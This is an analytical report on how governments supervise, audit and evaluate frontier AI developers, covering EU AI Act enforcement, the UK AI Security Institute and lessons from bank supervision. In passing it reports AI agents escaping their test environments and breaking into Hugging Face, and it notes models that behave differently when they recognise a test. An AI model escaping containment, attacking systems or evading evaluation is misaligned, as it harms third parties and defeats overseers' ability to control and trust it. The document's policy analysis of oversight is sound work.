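# Government audits and evaluations of frontier AI developers: do they improve risk management?

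## What does it mean for a government to supervise an AI developer?

Government supervision of AI developers is ongoing oversight, by public officials, of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, called frontier AI developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Officials who supervise them can demand information that the companies do not publish, and can use their own judgment in deciding how to respond. Banks have been supervised this way for generations, but AI developers have little experience of it. In the European Union, officials have been able to enforce the AI Act against them only since 2 August 2026, and the lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

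Supervision is meant to improve a developer's risk management, which is how the developer finds, measures, limits and monitors the harm its models could do, and decides who may stop a release. Evidence on whether supervision achieves this is easy to misread if we don't distinguish supervision from the other things governments do to AI companies.

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks, and officials ask it for the unreleased model, the logs of its staff's tests, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. This example is invented, but it resembles real requests. On 6 November 2026 the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against such developers, sent new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that had escaped from their test environments. In the best-known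 incident, some 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Her officials had already asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test models and how they monitor models once they are on the market.

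### Evaluation, audit and examination

Officials with access to an unreleased model can run an evaluation, which is a test of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. They might measure whether it can break into a computer network, then try to get it to comply with requests it normally refuses. An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, shows what the terms can be. OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before answering) and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's account before METR published it.

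An evaluation of a model does not examine most of the company that built it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists what tests of a finished model miss. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every copy in use. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but ECO also places the break-in during testing.

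The logs make an audit possible. An audit checks a company's claims, records and practices against a stated standard. If the developer has announced that its model gave no useful help with biological weapons, an auditor can look up which version the staff tested, how many attempts they allowed, and whether they left out any unfavorable runs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose private auditing of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They use "verification" to mean confirming a single claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training. An audit, as they define it, combines such checks with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices, and requires deep access to non-public information. They sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. At the highest, which is not yet feasible,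 an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

An audit is only as useful as the standard it applies, though, because a company with a lax safety policy can pass by following it. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards, and they warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change. OpenAI defines outside scrutiny more narrowly than they do. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Under that definition, assessors from outside the company would not read its minutes.

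Officials read the minutes as part of an examination, which is a single supervisory inquiry into a firm, conducted on its premises or from documents. Examiners can ask who attended, what evidence they saw, and what happened to any objections. They may then record a supervisory finding, which is a problem the firm must correct. But if nobody returns within six months of the examination, the finding is only a document on file, and the next model may go through a different committee. Supervision links one examination to the next, as officials return to check whether the firm has fixed the problem and decide what to do if it has not. However, much of supervision is confidential, so the public cannot see the findings or whether officials handled them leniently.

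### What there is to supervise

A developer's risk management starts with a safety framework, a published policy that states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. For instance, a framework might provide that once a model can give a novice real help toward a biological weapon, the company will not release it without filters that hold up against determined attackers. Pre-release tests are meant to show whether a model has crossed such a threshold. If it has, the company applies the safeguards, which can include training the model to refuse, blocking dangerous exchanges, or restricting who may use the strongest version. Separate security measures protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters.

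Developers also need to monitor the models they use themselves. Virkkunen told reporters that developers are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, which, if true, is a failure of the most basic risk management. Finally, somebody needs the authority to stop a release and the ability to use it when a launch date is close. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

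*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) covers a longer list of nine safety practices, including channels for reporting vulnerabilities, marks that identify AI-generated material, and controls on training data.

The published documents may omit some of the choices that matter most. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no one compels them to disclose these as decisions. A threshold can look strict in the framework while the people applying it have privately agreed that two negative tests are conclusive. Meeting minutes might show such an agreement.

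### Information plus discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills describes supervision as having two elements: robust powers to gather information, and discretion to act on it. His model is bank supervisors, who read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at all levels, look at new products before they reach the market, and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. They do this outside normal investigations, without first having to suspect a breach of the law. Discretion lets them choose the response, from informal advice to delaying a product launch to formal enforcement. Supervisors need information to choose a response well, and they need discretion to do more than observe or apply rules written for earlier models.

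For AI, Wills proposes a statute that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the company submits to supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly collect regular reports and spread good practice among developers. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

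Wills acknowledges that supervision carries risks. Officials may use their discretion arbitrarily or too zealously, and companies may not know how to comply. The supervisors' files would attract hackers, and the supervisors might grow too deferential to the industry, a form of regulatory capture. For these reasons, his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, limits supervision to cases where no other approach can achieve the objective, the objective outweighs the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

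The case for supervision depends largely on whether regulators could write good rules instead. Schuett and colleagues think they cannot yet. They recommend starting with high-level principles and close oversight, then moving toward specific rules over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can prescribe them. They say a reader who rejects those assumptions may prefer more rules from the start. By Wills's test, that reader would then have less reason to want supervisors.

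Supervision leaves the work of risk management with the company. Conti-Brown and Vanatta write that banks and the state share risk management unequally, with the bank controlling frontline risk management and the state unable to give up the residual risk. A supervised AI developer would likewise still run its own tests and make its own release decisions, but officials could question both.

### How often, and how many people

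Regimes that satisfy Wills's definition can still differ enormously in how closely officials examine companies. Bennett, in an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for what he calls dedicated continuous supervision. "Continuous" means that regulators monitor a company all the time instead of at fixed intervals. "Dedicated" means that staff give one company sustained attention and learn how it works. In American banking, the largest firms submit daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors occasionally make deeper inquiries. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Staff who know a firm that well can ask questions that aren't on any form, such as how the executives became comfortable with a decision.

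Bennett considers it an operational detail whether a government stations inspectors on site, as at American nuclear plants. One American bank regulator posts staff permanently inside large banks, while British regulators tend not to, and he expects AI supervision to resemble financial supervision in this respect.

He argues for bringing the whole package to AI because the technology is complex and moves quickly, and because developers may be tempted to game predictable reports. It is expensive, but he considers the cost manageable because only a handful of American companies work at the frontier. He acknowledges that banks and nuclear plants may have such regimes for political reasons, in which case the regimes' existence is weak evidence that they are a good idea.

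### From published reports to resident examiners

The instruments available to a government form a rough ladder of intrusiveness.

| Instrument | What outsiders obtain | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Safety frameworks, and system cards (a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) | Most of the content |
| Reports in a fixed form | Incident reports and other regular filings | What staff notice and treat as reportable |
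| Information requests | Answers to questions that officials choose | The wording, and the selection of documents |
| Model evaluations | Use of a model, sometimes before release | Often the version, the time and the tools |
| Audits | Internal records and interviews, for comparison with a standard | The standard itself, if it is the company's own policy |
| Examinations | Minutes, staff, premises, and answers to follow-up questions | Whatever nobody wrote down |
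| Resident examiners | Daily contact with people, meetings and systems | Private conversations |

The table is ordered by access, which can come without power. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has promised outside "embedded evaluators" access comparable to an employee's, starting with the consultancy Accenture. That would put them near the bottom of the table, next to resident examiners. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what the evaluators see and what reaches the public. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. A written request from the AI Office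 gives officials much less access but is backed by statute. Virkkunen described such requests as the usual first step, with investigations possible afterwards. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would combine inside access with public authority.

### The model or the company

In the invented case, the model and most of the logs are about a product, while the minutes are about an organisation. Lawmakers have to decide which of the two should bring a developer under oversight. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for the organisation, and give the example of a statute that covers any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

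The familiar alternative is to regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, such as the 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, a model whose performance depends heavily on how much computing it uses while answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. If dangerous capabilities triggered the law instead, a developer could avoid it by deliberately not looking for them.

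Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe risks that do not belong to any single model. A foreign state could steal an algorithm, an employee could sabotage a safety-critical system, or executives could quietly abolish an internal check. A company might also have a skilled agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it, and the danger would come from combining the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers, because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, whereas a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does later. Regulating the company also avoids the need to define a "new model" in law. The developer would report on new capabilities at regular intervals, and between those reports whenever it made a major decision.

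A company might try to evade a spending threshold by splitting its budget among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators have long experience with this tactic, and it would be hard to hide with so few firms at the frontier. A more serious difficulty is that dangerous capabilities may spread to small developers well behind the frontier, and the two authors admit that they have no very good answer to this. They also don't specify how strict the oversight should be, since their scheme could include anything from disclosure duties to nuclear-style inspection. The incidents of summer 2026 support them on one point, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and a regime concerned only with released models would have missed the attack.

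### What would count as improvement

Fewer or smaller harms would be the clearest sign of better risk management, but also the hardest to use as a measure. The catastrophes that worry governments most have not happened, so their rate cannot fall. Lesser incidents do happen, but the count depends on who looks for them. Virkkunen said that the AI Office received incident reports from the companies but still lacked an overall picture and learned of some cases from the press. If supervision made developers look harder for incidents, the number reported would probably rise at first, even while the risk was falling.

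Safeguards are easier to measure. Testers can attack the same filter before and after an inspection and record how long they take to get through. The result applies only to that filter and that style of attack, and it doesn't cover agents running inside the company.

Changed decisions come closest to the purpose of supervision. A developer might delay a release, limit access, extend its monitoring or give someone the power to refuse because of what officials found. It is hard to show that the findings caused the change, since the company might have done the same anyway. It also has reasons to credit outsiders with changes it had already planned, or to deny them credit for changes they forced. Good evidence would be a dated plan from before the finding and a different plan from after it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes influence on decisions a condition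 of success, and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence.

Scrutiny most reliably produces paperwork. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can encourage a box-ticking attitude, and Brundage and colleagues have the same concern about audits. Records have some value, since examiners can only review logs that were kept. But a developer that doubles the length of its system card has not improved its risk management if it still releases the same model on the same day with the same safeguards.

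## How could an inspection change a developer's behaviour?

An inspection (an evaluation, audit or examination) improves a developer's risk management only if people at the company do something differently as a result. They might become more careful because they fear a penalty. Inspectors might show them a problem they had missed, order them to correct it, or persuade them over months of regular meetings. Officials who visit several developers can also pass on good practices, and some officials can block a release until the company satisfies them. These mechanisms need different conditions, so a government can easily set up inspections that work through one of them and not the others.

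### Deterrence

The economic model of deterrence goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*. In his account, the public decides how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and it also chooses the size and form of the punishment. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that officials detect a violation and impose the penalty, *F* is what the penalty costs the company, and *G* is what the company gains by cutting corners.

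A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion could gain $200 million by skipping required tests and releasing a model early. If caught, it would pay the EU's maximum fine for such a company, which is 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion. The developer has a financial reason to run the tests only if the chance of detection exceeds 1 in 6 (200/1,200). If the chance is 5%, the expected fine is $60 million, and skipping the tests is profitable. To deter the developer at that rate of detection, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion, a tenth of its turnover.

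Now suppose that detection also leads officials to delay the model, which costs the developer another $400 million. The total penalty is then $1.6 billion, and the break-even chance of detection falls to 12.5%, which is still higher than the 5% chance of being detected.

A government with few inspectors can easily write larger penalties into law to compensate, but officials may not be willing to use them. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, a study by the Harvard law professor Tarullo, describes this problem in American banking. From 1863 a federal regulator could close a national bank that broke the law, but it had few milder options. Closing a bank often meant less credit for the local economy, so the regulator let some violations pass. Congress added milder options in 1966, when it let regulators order banks to stop unsafe practices and remove the officials responsible, and in 1978,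 when it added fines. An AI developer that expects officials never to revoke its licence can likewise treat *p* as close to zero for that penalty, however large *F* is.

The chance of detection also depends on how inspectors divide their time. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, used records of Federal Reserve supervisors' hours. A bank twice the size of another received 62% more hours, all else equal. A bank rated 3, on a scale where 1 is safest and 5 is worst, received 66% more than a bank rated 1. When banks in a district got into trouble, supervisors took the extra hours from small banks and left the hours for large ones unchanged. A small AI agency would also have to choose which developers to stop watching after a serious incident, and those developers would have less reason to fear detection.

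Penalising careful developers by mistake also weakens deterrence. If a careful developer faces a chance *q* of the same penalty, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > *G*, because taking care only lowers the chance of the penalty from *p* to *q*. In the example with the delay, a 5% chance of penalising a careful developer would raise the required chance of detection from 12.5% to 17.5%.

Environmental inspections offer some evidence that deterrence works. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed studies that mainly concerned the US Environmental Protection Agency and state governments. It found that enforcement reduced later violations at the firm it targeted (specific deterrence) and at other facilities (general deterrence), and that emissions also fell. But a later survey, *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, which also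 draws on research into tax and workplace safety, concludes that deterrence cannot fully explain how companies behave.

### What officials can see and what they can prove

Pollution is also unusually easy to regulate. Tarullo points out that officials can measure what a plant emits, but not whether a bank has kept its risk of failure below 1%. Bank regulators therefore write rules about things they can measure, such as how much of the owners' money is available to absorb losses. A law that limited an AI developer to a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would be just as hard to enforce. Lawmakers can instead require tests, records and safeguards that they hope track the risk.

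Supervisors often know more than they could put into a rule. A 2016 working paper by Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend, later published as *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2022), distinguishes observable from verifiable information. Information is observable if the supervisor can see it, and verifiable if someone can establish it well enough for a rule to depend on it, for example in court. Their blog post for Liberty Street Economics calls verifiable information "hard" and information that is only observable "soft". For example, a bank's capital is hard information, but whether its executives sideline the risk managers when they make an important decision is soft.

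An examiner can verify when someone at an AI developer signed off a release. By sitting in on the meetings, the examiner might also notice that the executives had made up their minds before the test results arrived. A rule that requires a signature would not catch this, and it would be nearly impossible to enforce one that requires executives to keep an open mind. An examiner with discretion over how to respond can still act, perhaps by asking to see the next test results before the executives do.

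Eisenbach and his co-authors model bank supervision as a sequence. The government first sets rules based on hard information. The bank then chooses a safer or riskier course, for example by deciding whether to manage its risks diligently. Supervisors monitor the bank, receive a signal that may be wrong in either direction, and choose a response. No one learns until later whether the loans went bad. Monitoring makes the signal more reliable and also discourages the bank from taking too much risk. Discretion is valuable because supervisors choose their response after seeing the signal, whereas the government had to set the rules before it.

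This flexibility has a drawback. According to the same post, banks would behave better if supervisors could commit in advance to harsher action than will seem sensible when the time comes. If an AI developer has released a model without adequate safeguards and millions of customers now depend on it, officials may reasonably decide that withdrawing it would do more harm than good, and accept a promise to fix it. But a developer that foresees this leniency has less reason to delay the release until the safeguards are adequate.

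Examiners' discretion also makes the outcome depend on who carries out the inspection. Slides from Columbia SIPA (2026) summarise research in which different examiners rated the same bank differently, and federal examiners were systematically stricter than state examiners. A firm might attribute a bad rating to a strict examiner and wait for a different one.

Bank supervisors may notice some problems that outsiders miss. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hirtle and Lucca compared the issues that supervisors raised with the questions that market analysts asked on banks' earnings calls. The two groups raised similar issues when these rested on hard information, such as loan quality. Other supervisory issues appeared to reflect soft information and were less closely related to anything outsiders could observe. However, the issues that most affected a bank's rating concerned capital and loans, which analysts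 also watch.

### Problems the company had missed

An inspection might also lead a developer to correct an honest mistake. Its staff might give a model too few attempts at a dangerous task, or poor tools, and take the low score as reassuring. The threat of a fine won't make them correct an error they don't know about, but an inspector who repeats the test properly might reveal it.

For an inspection to change a company's behaviour without orders or penalties, the inspectors must bring something the company lacks, such as secret knowledge about weapons, a better method, or no stake in the launch date. They must also report while there is still time to act, and the company must want to fix the problem. If it does, the inspectors may need no legal authority, so a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers, can still be useful.

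The same mechanism exists in banking. Tarullo notes that a flaw in a bank's own risk model, intentional or not, can lead the bank to underestimate its possible losses and so hold too little capital. Supervisors who review the model may find the flaw even when the bank believes it is following the rule.

### Correction, persuasion and borrowed practice

If a developer knows about a problem but hasn't fixed it because the work is expensive or dull, officials need the power to require a correction. Tarullo writes that a low rating usually obliges an American bank to draw up a plan for improvement. The bank may also have to pay higher deposit insurance premiums and seek approval before changing its directors or senior managers. These consequences give it a reason to act even without a fine.

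Officials must also be able to tell whether the company has made the correction. If they tell it to "improve monitoring of internal agents", the company may only write a memo about monitoring. An order to monitor every internal copy of a model by March and hand over the logs is much easier to check. But such a specific order can miss the original concern, which may have been that nobody reads the logs.

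Most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding, but in Tarullo's judgment it usually changes what the banks do. Wills gives one reason this might also happen with AI developers. A company that shares information and responds to concerns can expect lighter oversight. Examiners might also persuade a developer without the prospect of lighter oversight. For example, a head of safety who has lost an argument about a launch may win it after an examiner asks the chief executive the same question. This depends on examiners who know the subject, stay long enough to earn some trust, and meet the people who make the decisions. However, examiners who stay a long time may begin to see the launch date as the company does.

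Officials who visit several developers will notice that one does something better than the rest, and Wills proposes that they spread that practice. To do so, they need to describe what they saw without giving away trade secrets. They also have to recognise a good practice, which is difficult in a young field. If they recommend the same monitoring tool to every developer and the tool has a blind spot, every developer will have that blind spot.

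### Holding back a release

A fine comes after a violation, whereas officials with power over a release can act before the public is exposed to the model. They also might not have to prove a breach, if the law requires the developer to satisfy them before release. The invented developer described earlier could gain $200 million by skipping tests. If officials reliably hold every model that lacks the tests, skipping them would almost certainly lead to the delay, which would cost the developer $400 million and outweigh the gain even without a fine.

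Bank regulators have a similar power when banks want to merge. According to Tarullo, they can withhold approval because of doubts about a bank's management or the effect on financial stability. Mergers are often urgent, and banks may address supervisors' concerns considerably more diligently around the time of an application. An AI developer racing a competitor to market would have a similar reason to cooperate.

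To block a release, the officials need advance notice, the skill to judge the model in the time available, and the courage to refuse when the company, and perhaps their own ministers, want the model released. This power applies only to releases, so it would not prevent harm during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

### How inspection can backfire

Companies prepare for inspections, which helps if the inspection resembles the real danger but can otherwise be wasted effort or even harmful. Suppose officials try the same twenty attacks on a model's safeguards each time. The developer can train the model to resist those twenty, and the results will improve even if a slightly different attack still works. The model may also behave better when it detects a test. Officials can change the attacks and arrive unannounced, but this makes it harder to compare results from year to year.

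A company may also move risk into activities that nobody inspects. Tarullo writes that the first international rules on bank capital required banks to hold capital only against promises to lend for more than a year, so a high percentage of credit lines came to last just under a year. Regulators had presumably based the rule on past experience with a mixture of short and long promises, so the new, longer mixture was riskier than they had assumed. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, they imposed charges on all committed credit lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer more lines that are formally "uncommitted" while informally assuring customers that they will honour them. Banks don't formally report these lines, so regulators need someone inside the bank to spot them.

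*Certainty of Punishment*, a paper on how the likelihood and severity of penalties interact, cites two studies in which a greater threat of inspection appeared to increase certain categories of emissions. Firms may have shifted pollution from one category to another, though the result alone doesn't establish this. An AI developer could similarly avoid scrutiny by keeping its strongest model for internal use, or by describing a large change to a model as a minor update.

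People may wrongly take a passed inspection as proof of safety. After three large American banks failed in 2023, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, warned that rules can give supervisors and the public "false comfort". A clean test result can do the same. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw and a test catches 60% of such flaws, with no false alarms. A model that passes still has about a 4% chance of having the flaw. That is lower than 10%, but it would be a poor reason to remove other safeguards.

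The developer may also start to rely on the inspectors to find flaws. If its own staff catch 80% of serious flaws and government testers catch half of whatever the staff miss, together they miss 10%. If the company then cuts its own testing so that its staff catch only 40%, together they miss 30%, which is more than the 20% the company missed before inspections began. Officials can guard against this by inspecting how the company tests its models and by holding it responsible even for flaws the inspectors missed.

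### Telling the mechanisms apart

A government that wants to improve its inspections needs to know which mechanism changes developers' behaviour. If developers are responding to fines, more inspectors might help even if they are only moderately skilled, but if the benefit comes from finding mistakes, a few excellent testers would be more useful. Each mechanism should leave somewhat different evidence.

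| Mechanism | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Developers change before anyone inspects them, or after officials fine a competitor |
| Discovery | Staff did not know about the problem, and fix it even though officials cannot punish them |
| Required correction | Staff knew about the problem, left it alone, and fix it only after an order |
| Persuasion | The company changes without an order, and change slows when a trusted examiner leaves |
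| Spread of good practice | A practice reaches a second developer through officials who saw it at the first, before anyone publishes it |
| Power over release | Changes cluster just before launches, and models for internal use see fewer of them |

Real cases will often fit more than one row. Gray and Shimshack attribute the fall in violations at firms that regulators had not targeted to general deterrence, but some of those firms might have learned a better method from the same inspectors. A researcher could separate the two explanations by checking whether the improvement followed news of a penalty or a visit from an inspector.

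Liberty Street Economics argues that when a bank fails, it is nearly impossible to tell from the failure alone whether the bank took too much risk or was unlucky, and whether its supervisors misread the signs. Researchers therefore need many comparable cases. In the United States, federal and state examiners take turns at some banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare strict and lenient examiners at the same bank. But according to slides from Columbia SIPA, the rotation stops once a bank is in trouble, which is when the examiner's strictness may matter most. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and no such rotation, so for now researchers will have to rely mostly on internal records and interviews with the people who made the decisions.

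## What powers do governments have over frontier developers today?

In the invented case, officials want a developer's model, test logs and minutes three weeks before a release. In the European Union, officials can demand much of this and fine the developer if it refuses. In the United Kingdom, and at the federal level in the United States, government testers depend on the developer's consent. China requires a security assessment before a company can offer a chatbot to the public, but the assessment mostly covers what the chatbot says.

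### The European Union: from request to recall

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not investigate a provider, order corrective measures or impose a fine (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have the heaviest duties. They must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). The duties bind these providers whether or not they sign a voluntary code of practice, which they can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and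 Meta did not sign.

Officials normally start with Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawyers may send the answer, but the provider remains responsible for it. The Commission can make a request without suspecting a breach, but its questions must relate to compliance with the Act. It therefore has less freedom to make general inquiries than the bank supervisors Wills describes.

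If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member state representatives. The office can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. Officials may also make the provider switch off logging of their work with the model, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This makes it harder for the provider to train its next model on the testers' prompts.

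The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward in a small field, since evaluators with experience of frontier models have usually gained it by working with the developers.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with the Act, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the German trade publication etailment reports in *EU-Kommission* (2026). A provider may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Article 94 protects the provider's procedural rights. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's note on the new powers, these include a right to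 be heard before officials take a measure, except in an emergency.

The Act calls these measures requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 also allows fines for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Commission can impose any of these fines only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

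A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. A fine would come too late to affect a launch three weeks away, because the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings. To act faster, officials would have to use interim measures. Under the European Commission's regulation, they can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if the provider appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. This is the closest the EU comes to a power over release, and officials can use it to stop a launch only if they learn enough beforehand to make their case.

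The Act also gives officials more access to the model than to the company. Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for visits to a developer's offices or interviews with its staff. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, describes a separate power to inspect premises and interview people, but that power covers AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, and not the underlying model. Officials who want to know why executives approved a model would usually have to ask in writing.

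### The first requests for information

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026. Mätzler's date of 24 August fits the other evidence better than Mondaq's date of 29 August. On 26 August Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported a Commission spokesman's confirmation the same day. The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), which may explain the later date.

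Sources also disagree about whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, where the AI Act uses that phrase elsewhere, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system but risks a fine if it answers with misleading information. Yet Mondaq calls the August requests legally binding.

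The Commission's own text supports Mondaq. Article 91 says that a provider "shall supply the information requested", and it does not distinguish simple requests from other kinds. Virkkunen had also told the European Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The August letters were therefore legally binding, even if the Commission meant them as a mild first step. But a company that ignores a request may not be fined immediately. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one faces a fine.

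The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Officials asked how the companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they take outside safety recommendations into account. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, mostly because they had not published a training data summary or had not answered earlier informal inquiries. Virkkunen said some providers received no request because her officials had already been talking closely with them for months. In October she told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

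The question about outside recommendations is especially useful because the answers could show whether evaluations change what developers do. In November, ECO reported that the AI Office was still analysing the replies.

By then the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about escaped agents. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Other questions concerned reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

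Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies but may wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Such proceedings would test how far the Act applies to a developer's internal work. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during testing, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

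### Who does the work in Brussels

The AI Office had more than 140 staff when Virkkunen replied to Parliament, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. In 2014, the Federal Reserve's teams for the eight largest bank holding companies totaled 120 to 160 people, three or four times as many as the AI safety unit.

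The AI Office has outside help. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford, and a tool through which whistleblowers can report violations. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel for complaints. These channels could matter a great deal because the office has learned of some incidents from the press. etailment reports that the Commission is also building secure environments in which to test models itself.

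It is less certain whether officials will use their strongest powers. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, and Bloomberg notes that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions further. But in an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups call for evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

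### The United Kingdom: access by consent

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the government's science and technology department. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, several leading developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before release, but the agreement has no legal force. UK AISI tests models with developers' permission and cannot compel a company to hand over a model or a document. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the company and ministers, but it cannot order a repair or delay the launch.

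UK AISI is nonetheless well funded, with a budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The AI Office is in nearly the opposite position, with strong powers and a small safety unit. However, UK AISI can lose its access, which gives it a reason to avoid antagonising the companies it tests.

### The United States: agreements, orders and state laws

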